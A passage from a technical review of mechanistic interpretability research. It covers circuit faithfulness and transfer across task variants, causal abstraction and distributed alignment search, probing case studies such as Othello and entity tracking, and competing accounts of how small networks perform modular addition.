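f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the average logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, and "empty" is the model with every connection replaced by its value on a reference prompt. A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0.

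To test a transfer, they ran the circuit from one variant on another variant's prompts and compared its score with that of the circuit found for that second variant. The transfer failed if the first circuit's score was lower by more than resampling the test prompts would produce. They compared only variants that differed in one respect and left out models that were too inaccurate on a task. This gave 136 pairs, counting each model separately.

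| Task | Variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which item is in which box) | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that in fewer than half of the pairs, a circuit from one variant is "faithful to all other variants of its task". This wording is broader than their test, which compared only two variants at a time. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). When each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, so a circuit was more likely than not to work on the other variant. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so it dominates the total.

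The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. They include the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y" in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the lettered prompts, compared with 0.83 for the lettered prompts' own circuit. The circuit for lettered prompts scored 0.60 on the prompts with names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may merely overlap.

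Comparing the circuits' connections is less informative. For pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the median overlap (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) was 0.45. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.

### A single name for several behaviours

It is hard to say whether entity binding is one behaviour or several. A typical prompt lists eight items and their boxes, "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and so on, and ends with "Box E contains the". To a person, asking about the first box or the last is the same task. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for the first item scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth item scored 0.93 on those prompts. The circuit for the eighth item did transfer to prompts about the first. In Llama-3.1, neither circuit transferred to the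 other's prompts.

This does not imply that the model has eight separate mechanisms, or even two. In Qwen2.5, the circuits for neighbouring positions share more connections than those for distant ones, and transfer also weakens with distance, so there is no obvious boundary between one behaviour and the next. Rai and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier research had described one circuit. If several mechanisms contribute to every answer in different proportions, sorting the prompts into groups will not separate the mechanisms.

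The indirect-object task divides more cleanly, but not in the same way in every model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the giver or the recipient was named first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the templates.

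On giver-first prompts, four heads in GPT-2 small mark the recipient as the second item in a pair, and name mover 9.9 uses this mark to find the name. When the recipient comes first, the mark is not available, and the same head relies on more general cues. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and the researchers treat them as suggestive. The transfer scores in Rai and colleagues' study give some independent support for the split. On giver-first prompts, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 and the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. On recipient-first prompts, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 for the giver-first circuit and 0.59 for the recipient-first circuit.

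### Grouping inputs by mechanism

These results support a general objection to circuit research. People define tasks by what the answers have in common, but the mechanisms in a trained network may be divided differently. The usual method cannot detect this mismatch because it averages over all the prompts and always returns one circuit.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the prompts used to find it mix two tasks. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 on a set of prompts that was half addition and half entity binding. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. By comparison, the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on binding, and the one found on binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. Not every mixed circuit did well on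 both tasks. One found with a cruder way of estimating contributions scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding.

To remedy this, they record which connections contribute to the answer on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar records, and then find a circuit for each cluster. The clustering completely separated different tasks. It also mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these pairs, each cluster's circuit clearly explained a different variant, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

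So the remedy works best where the differences are already large. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within a task to the number of variants, because the automatic criterion produced too many. If the estimates of each connection's contribution are wrong, both the groups and the circuits will be wrong too.

Revising the definition of a behaviour in this way is normal in science. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of vision, which researchers divided into at least two processes after finding separate pathways in the brain. One pathway identifies objects, and the other locates them or, on a later view, detects possibilities for action. Each process can be described without mentioning its pathway, so researchers can test whether the pathway carries it out. A cluster of prompts may have no such independent description. In GPT-2 small, two clusters contained the lettered indirect-object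 prompts, but only one of the resulting circuits worked best on those prompts. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. Until researchers can do that without consulting the circuit, they can always explain a circuit's failure on a new prompt by saying that the prompt belongs to another cluster.

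## Task variables: what the network keeps track of

The claim that a network represents a task variable can mean three things. The weakest is that an observer can recover the variable's value from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that changing those activations changes the output. The strongest is that changing the activations to encode a new value produces the output that a proposed algorithm would give for that value.

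### Decoding a variable and changing it

Researchers test the first claim with a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and picks the value with the highest sum. The network may not use what a probe recovers, as with the arithmetic networks that Hupkes and colleagues studied. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

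Researchers test the second claim by patching or knocking out the relevant activations, but this does not show what those activations represent. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes from disturbing downstream circuits, so it does not show what the region itself does.

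The third claim predicts a particular new output, and an interchange intervention tests whether the network produces it. Drawing on the philosophy of representation, Millière and Buckner also require that the network be able to misrepresent the variable. The activation should sometimes hold the wrong value, and the network should then use that value.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes the third claim precise by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. In the network, the variables are the activations. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the rules for the others unchanged.

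An alignment assigns a group of activations to each variable in the algorithm and may leave other activations unassigned. The alignment map, τ, translates the values of each group into values of the corresponding variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention i that the alignment covers satisfies

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i),

where ω(i) is the same intervention translated into the algorithm's variables. Computing with the network and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping first and then computing with the algorithm.

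For example, suppose an algorithm adds three numbers as (a + b) + c and stores the intermediate sum S = a + b. On the target input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), S is 9 and the output is 16. Running the algorithm on the target with S taken from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is not its normal output on either input.

Suppose a network has two neurons, x = a + b and y = c, and outputs x + y. The alignment map reads S directly from x. Copying x from the source into the target gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts.

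The algorithm a + (b + c) gives the same outputs on every input, but its intermediate sum, b + c, cannot be aligned with these neurons. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give x = 3 and y = 3, but b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no function of x and y can compute it. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails in such cases.

A second network also adds the three numbers, but it mixes S and c in both neurons. Its neurons are x = S + 2c and y = 2S − c, and its output is 0.6x + 0.2y, which equals S + c. S equals (x + 2y)/5, so it lies along the direction (1, 2) instead of in one neuron. The source and target activations differ by (14, 8), and the part of that difference along (1, 2) is (6, 12).

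| Copied from source to target | Activations (x, y) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (9, 3) | 6 |
| Neuron x | (23, 3) | 14.4 |
| Neuron y | (9, 11) | 7.6 |
| Both neurons | (23, 11) | 16 |
| The part along (1, 2) | (15, 15) | 12 |

Copying either neuron changes the output, which is enough for the second claim. Only the copy along (1, 2) gives 12, so only that copy supports the claim that the network uses S the way the algorithm does.

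Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a target input tₖ and a source input sₖ,

IIA = (1/n) Σₖ 1[N(tₖ, sₖ) = A(tₖ, sₖ)].

Here N(tₖ, sₖ) is the network's output on the target when the aligned activations come from the source, and A(tₖ, sₖ) is the algorithm's output when the variable's value comes from the source. The indicator 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If every source is identical to its target, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

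The score depends heavily on which pairs are used. With the source (2, 1, 5), for instance, S is still 3 and the output on the target should stay at 6, so an intervention that does nothing passes. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another method for locating variables, criticises earlier work for mixing such pairs with pairs in which the variable changes, because a method that finds nothing can then get a high average. *PLOT* scores the two kinds separately.

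### Learning where a variable is

In the second network, one can work out the direction (1, 2) from the formulas for the neurons. In a trained network, researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, by gradient descent. If h(t) and h(s) are the activation vectors on the target and the source, the method replaces h(t) with

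h(t) + P(h(s) − h(t)),

where P projects onto the subspace. The search starts from random directions. For each training pair, it runs the network with this replacement and adjusts the subspace to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the number of directions and usually repeats the search at several layers and token positions.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task on two pairs of shapes. The output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. Geiger and colleagues first built a small network by hand, with a separate group of neurons for each variable. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and a program confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention, including the 81³ =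 531,441 combinations that take the two variables from two different sources.

They then trained a network of the same design on the task. Its weights did not indicate whether it used this algorithm, but DAS found a rotation of a hidden vector under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

### Current results on the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark tests methods for locating circuits in one track and methods for locating variables in another. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. The target "17+25" has a carry of 1 and the source "30+47" has a carry of 0, so replacing the target's carry with the source's should change the network's answer from 42 to 32.

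For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example that separates the two variables. The target question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right. The source question has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. If an intervention transfers the position from the source to the target, the target's answer should become "A", but if it transfers the letter, the answer should become "D".

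The table gives the IIA, in per cent, for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

| What the method copies | Position of the answer | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | – |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
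| Selected coordinates of the vector | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| A subspace from DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | – | 53 (65) | 70 (79) |
| DAS with a small nonlinear network | 81 (94) | – | 70 (78) |
| A subspace from Muratore and Mathis's method | 80 (91) | 52 (64) | – |

There is good evidence that models keep track of the position of the answer, but only weak evidence that they keep track of the carry. In Gemma-2 2B, Mueller and colleagues found that no method they tried located the carry better than chance. They suggest that results are better for Llama because it processes a multi-digit number as one token. The models may not compute a carry, or may represent it in a form these methods cannot find.

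The two nonlinear variants come from a 2025 competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that both gained about 12 points over DAS on the country variable. They also warn that a flexible method may construct a variable the network does not have, since an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm. The simpler variant did as well as the more flexible one on the country variable, so the gain does not seem to depend on the extra flexibility, though this does not settle whether the network uses what the variants found.

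Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA uses only the algorithm's answers. Their method therefore needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. It learns from the model's own probabilities over those answers, without labels for the correct one. With the same data and amount of training, it matched DAS on multiple-choice questions. It did worse on the attributes of cities, where the model's probabilities are more spread out.

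Training a subspace on the model's own answers rather than the correct ones matters when the model is wrong. Using school science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the probabilities of Gemma-2 2B and another on the correct answers. They then tested both on 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. The first subspace transferred the model's wrong answer in 85.9% of the pairs and the second in 72.1%. On MIB's usual score, which counts only correct answers, the second subspace does slightly better, at 71.5% to 70.0%.

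The same researchers also tested whether the position variable depends on how the options are labelled. Using subspaces trained on questions with the original letters, they swapped activations from digit-labelled questions into letter-labelled ones. The model then chose the option at the source question's position in at least 92% of pairs. When they swapped activations from letter-labelled questions into digit-labelled ones, it did so in less than half, although it answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace carries the position for both kinds of label, but on digit-labelled questions the model must also rely on something else.

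### Whether learned subspaces can mislead

Patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even though the network does not normally use that subspace. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that this had happened in published work because the patch activated a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, u and v. It stores the variable in u, which is −1 on the target and 1 on the source, but no later part of the network uses u. The output depends on v, which is 0 on every input.

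Copying both neurons gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so this pair of neurons does not pass the variable on. The difference between source and target is (2, 0), and its component along the direction (1, 1) is (1, 1). Copying only that component gives (0, 1), which raises v and changes the output. A search that rewards changes in the output can select this direction, and a probe would detect the variable along it.

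Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitively correct. They attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined the role of training more generally. They proved that when a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-neuron example, copying along (1, 1) raises the output by 1, copying along (1, −1) lowers it by 1, and copying both has no effect.

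This happens often in practice. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole vector. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the output reaches the intended answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with an objective that targets the effect of changing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess at the last vector before the output. IIA can miss the problem because it counts a prediction as correct whether it barely changes or changes by far too much.

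These results support Wu and colleagues' point about training, but they also mean a large effect is poor evidence that a subspace isolates a variable. Copying the whole vector is a useful check when the predicted answer is the source's own answer, but it is less useful when the algorithm predicts something else. In the addition example, copying both neurons gives 16 and the prediction is 12, so copying a good subspace should match the prediction better than copying the whole vector. The same applies when the variable is the position of an answer and the two questions have different labels.

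### Othello and the choice of variable

Even a sound method depends on the researcher's choice of variable. A well-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to predict legal moves for whichever player was next.

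They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did well, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear code. The network also used this information, because when the researchers changed the activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board.

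In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe could read the board accurately, and moving the activations along the probe's directions was enough to change the network's predicted moves.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is:

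| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Let p be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does, and let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc is black when p and m are equal. A linear probe with inputs p and m computes αp + βm + γ, which would have to be positive in both cases where the disc is black and negative in both cases where it is white. But the outputs for the two black cases add up to 2γ, and so do the outputs for the two white cases. Since 2γ can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. So if a network represents ownership linearly, its representation of colour will appear nonlinear.

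Ownership also suits the task better because it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players. The encoding looked complicated in the first probes only because the researchers had tested for colour instead of ownership.

### Tracking objects through changes

Language models pose a similar problem when a text describes objects that move. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of the contents of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They tested whether CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, keeps a running record of every box, as a person might.

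One set of linear probes at the last token predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted only whether it was in the box being asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The second was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. This suggests that the model gathers the contents of that one box when it reaches the question. However, as the Othello case shows, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

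The researchers then looked for the variable the model uses to handle "remove". Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a box at two places in the instruction, the object's name and the box number, and they were more accurate at the box number. Erasing the information at the object's name in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not, so the model was not using the information from the place where it was easier to decode.

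Tang and colleagues concluded that the model marks an object as removed from everywhere rather than from a particular box. The two variables give the same answer in the original prompts because each object occurs only once. The team wrote three kinds of prompt in which the answers differ, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| New prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
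|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the instruction removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The instructions remove an object and then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The predicted errors were common in CodeLlama-13B. Erasing the mark at the best layer corrected 66% of the errors on the first kind of prompt and 73% on the second, but only 24% on the third, where the model also has to respect the order of the instructions. A permanent mark on the object would not explain why the larger model almost never failed on the third kind. Tang and colleagues also looked for the circuit that uses the mark to keep an object out of the answer, but did not find it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the variable than for the operation that uses it.

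## Operations: when two networks run the same algorithm

Two networks can represent the same task variables but compute one from another in different ways. An account of the operations states what each step computes, which variables it needs, and which steps must come before it. Researchers have studied small networks trained on arithmetic to find out when two such accounts describe the same algorithm, and they disagree about the best-known case.

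### RASP, a notation for operations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP block does. Two other instructions together move information between positions, as an attention head does. The first, `select`, compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as holding the same token. The second, `aggregate`, gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it. Another instruction counts the marked positions.

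A program for sorting the numbers 30, 10, 20 has two steps:

1. For each number, mark the smaller numbers and count them. The counts are 2, 0 and 1.
2. At each position, counting from zero, mark the number whose count equals that position and copy it there. The result is 10, 20, 30.

The counts are a task variable. Step 2 depends on them, so it needs a later attention layer than step 1. Weiss and colleagues use such dependencies to set an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a task requires.

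*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs, including this one, into transformer weights. It lists every value that each variable can take, converts each elementwise instruction into an MLP block and each `select`–`aggregate` pair into an attention head, and arranges these in layers. It also gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. Researchers can therefore test an interpretability method on a network whose algorithm and alignment map they already know. However, these networks are unusually tidy, whereas trained networks often pack many variables into shared directions.

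The reverse translation, from network to program, is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a dialect of RASP and then removed every instruction they could. They accepted a program if it made the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the full program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which count the characters and output the most common one, so in this notation the two networks run the same algorithm.

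Other extracted programs differ from what a person might write. The network trained to sort writes the list one number at a time, each time looking for the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote, rather than counting smaller numbers. The researchers extracted two different programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. One uses an elementwise step to record sequences of three tokens, while the other uses only attention steps.

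The method works mainly on networks that also handle longer inputs than they saw in training. Where networks could do this, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 9 of 14 artificial languages. It succeeded on none of the six tasks and languages where they could not. A network that relies on a patchwork of rules may have no short program to extract.

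RASP also leaves some operations undescribed, because an elementwise instruction can apply any function. A program for adding two numbers on a clock face could gather both numbers at one position and then apply the function "add, then subtract 12 if necessary". The program doesn't describe how the network computes that function.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out an algorithm from the weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza.

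Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. The number a becomes the vector (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30°.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles using the standard identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb.

It then compares the result with the vector for each possible answer c, which gives the logit

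Q(clock) = cos w(a + b − c).

This is largest when c is the correct answer. The algorithm has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which an attention head can do because it multiplies attention weights by the vectors it moves.

The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. By another standard identity, the average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the circle into slices. To find the right slice, the network needs only absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily. If the average is (x, y), one version computes

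α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

and gives each answer the logit α cos wc + β sin wc. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, this doubles the angle of the average, and the logit is approximately

Q(pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The table shows the calculation for 10 + 3 and, for comparison, for 7 + 6, which also equals 1 on a 12-hour clock.

| | 10 + 3 | 7 + 6 |
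|---|---|---|
| Vector for the first number | (0.50, −0.87) | (−0.87, −0.50) |
| Vector for the second number | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Clock: vector for the sum | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Clock: logits for 12, 1 and 2 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 |
| Pizza: average of the vectors | (0.25, 0.07) | (−0.93, −0.25) |
| Pizza: length of the average | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Pizza: α and β | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.68, 0.35 |
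| Pizza: logits for 12, 1 and 2 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.77, 0.65 |

Both algorithms give 1 for 7 + 6 and for 10 + 3. The clock's logits are the same each time, but the pizza's are almost four times as large for 7 + 6 as for 10 + 3. On the circle, 7 and 6 are next to each other, so their midpoint is near the edge, while 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart the numbers are.

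The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle. The averages for 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 are both at the centre, although the answers are 12 and 2. An odd modulus has no exact opposites. Trained networks also use several circles with different frequencies, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal, both trained with p = 59. When they reduced each network's embeddings to a single circle, the fixed-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. When they varied attention strength between these extremes, networks switched abruptly from one pattern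 to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

They also introduced a score called distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies among all pairs. The score was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. But these labels apply to a minority of networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in the main experiments had circular embeddings, as did about a tenth or less of the networks with two to four layers.

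A close fit between a network's logits and one of the formulas is weak evidence, because the formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial pizza logits and found that clock-like terms alone explained 81% of their variance. A better test is whether adding pizza terms improves the fit. Adding them raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial logits, but by at most 0.12 points for the paper's trained networks.

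### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*The Clock and the Pizza* treats an algorithm as what a network does on one circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), looks instead at how the circles work together. They argue that all the networks they studied follow one template, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

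With the Chinese remainder theorem, we can replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with small ones. Suppose an answer lies between 0 and 90 and leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Each set is a coset, which consists of the numbers that leave the same remainder after division by a given modulus.

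Neurons can pick out cosets because their responses to numbers are periodic. For example, a neuron's response to a might be cos(2πfa/n), where n is the modulus and the frequency f is 11. If n is 66, the response is exactly 1 at the multiples of 6 from 0 to 60, which form a coset.

If n is 67, which is prime, only 0 gives a response of exactly 1. But 6 and 61 give 0.996, 12 and 55 give 0.98, and the response declines gradually with each further step of six. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In general it consists of the numbers within a few steps of a centre c,

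{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps and d is the step size. When f and n have no common factor, d is the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 after division by n. For n = 67 and f = 11, d is 61, which is the same as a step of −6.

Each frequency therefore leaves several candidates for the answer. The network adds the logits from all its frequencies. Every wave peaks at the correct answer, while their other high points mostly fall on different numbers and so do not reinforce each other.

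A few frequencies are enough even when the modulus is large. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses m random frequencies and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The required number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, which mathematicians write as O(log n). In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

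The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' attention designs. In the MLPs, the researchers could replace every neuron with simple sine waves in a and b without losing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings did not fit the logarithmic pattern. They learned about n/2 frequencies, far more than they needed, and the researchers do not know why adding depth or embeddings changes this.

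The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is loose, since a prime modulus can't be factored to split the problem into smaller ones. The best evidence for the comparison comes from modulus 66, where networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But McCracken and colleagues also report that networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others, and that the neurons for both kinds of frequency looked much the same.

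### The case against the clock

The shared template does not determine whether networks differ within one frequency. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that they mostly do not, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument starts from the input to a typical neuron in the first MLP block, before the nonlinear function. It has the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

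(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their vectors, which is twice the pizza average. Together, the neurons for one frequency represent a point on a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons preserve the positions of a and b on their separate circles, and the possible pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the clock's vector for a + b.

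To see which case occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. When φ and ψ are equal, a neuron's response peaks at a = b. In transformers with either kind of attention, most neurons peaked at or near a = b. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, the peaks were widely spread, as they must be for a torus. They also analysed two of Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. For the frequency they examined in each, both networks represented a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

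This is strong evidence that the network labelled a clock contains the variable that the pizza algorithm uses, but it doesn't show that the two networks are identical. The differences between the attention designs were small but statistically significant. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' scores separates every pair of networks, but one of them differs considerably on average. That score tests whether the output responds the same way to changes in each input vector. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformer respond to a + b directly. This requires the kind of multiplication that the clock uses, so the network seems to do a little multiplication as well as averaging.

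The topological evidence is weaker than the geometric evidence. The comparison of representations in deeper networks used counts of connected pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. These counts distinguish a disc from a circle or a torus, but not from a solid ball or a single point. Even an exact match between representations is evidence only about task variables, because two networks that both compute the averaged vector could still use different steps to get from it to the answer.

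### How much detail an algorithm includes

Whether these networks run one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. One program may store the points still to visit in a linked list and another in a queue, but both carry out breadth-first search.

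| Description, from coarse to fine | Do networks with fixed and ordinary attention share it? |
|---|---|
| Add the numbers and take the remainder | Yes |
| Combine several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| On each circle, average the two vectors | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; mostly yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
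| Use the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Not in general |

Even two training runs of the same design can differ in the last row. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns. Zhong and colleagues claim that networks learn different algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues claim that they share one. These claims are compatible because they concern different rows. The dispute over the third row, however, is a real disagreement about what the networks compute.

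One objection to a shared template is that any two networks that solve a task will look alike if the description is coarse enough. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come close to such a description when they suggest that all four designs carry out the same map from a torus to a circle. Two inputs on circles always form a torus, and the answer lies on a circle. Any network, including one that uses the clock, carries out that map if it represents its inputs and answers this way and adds correctly, so no experiment on such a network could count against the claim.

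McCracken and colleagues' template excludes some networks that would add correctly, so it is not empty in this way. It would not fit a network that had memorised every sum in a table, or one that needed a number of frequencies proportional to the modulus. The template specifies steps for reaching the answer, so it describes operations in the four-level scheme, although McCracken and colleagues place it at Marr's computational level.

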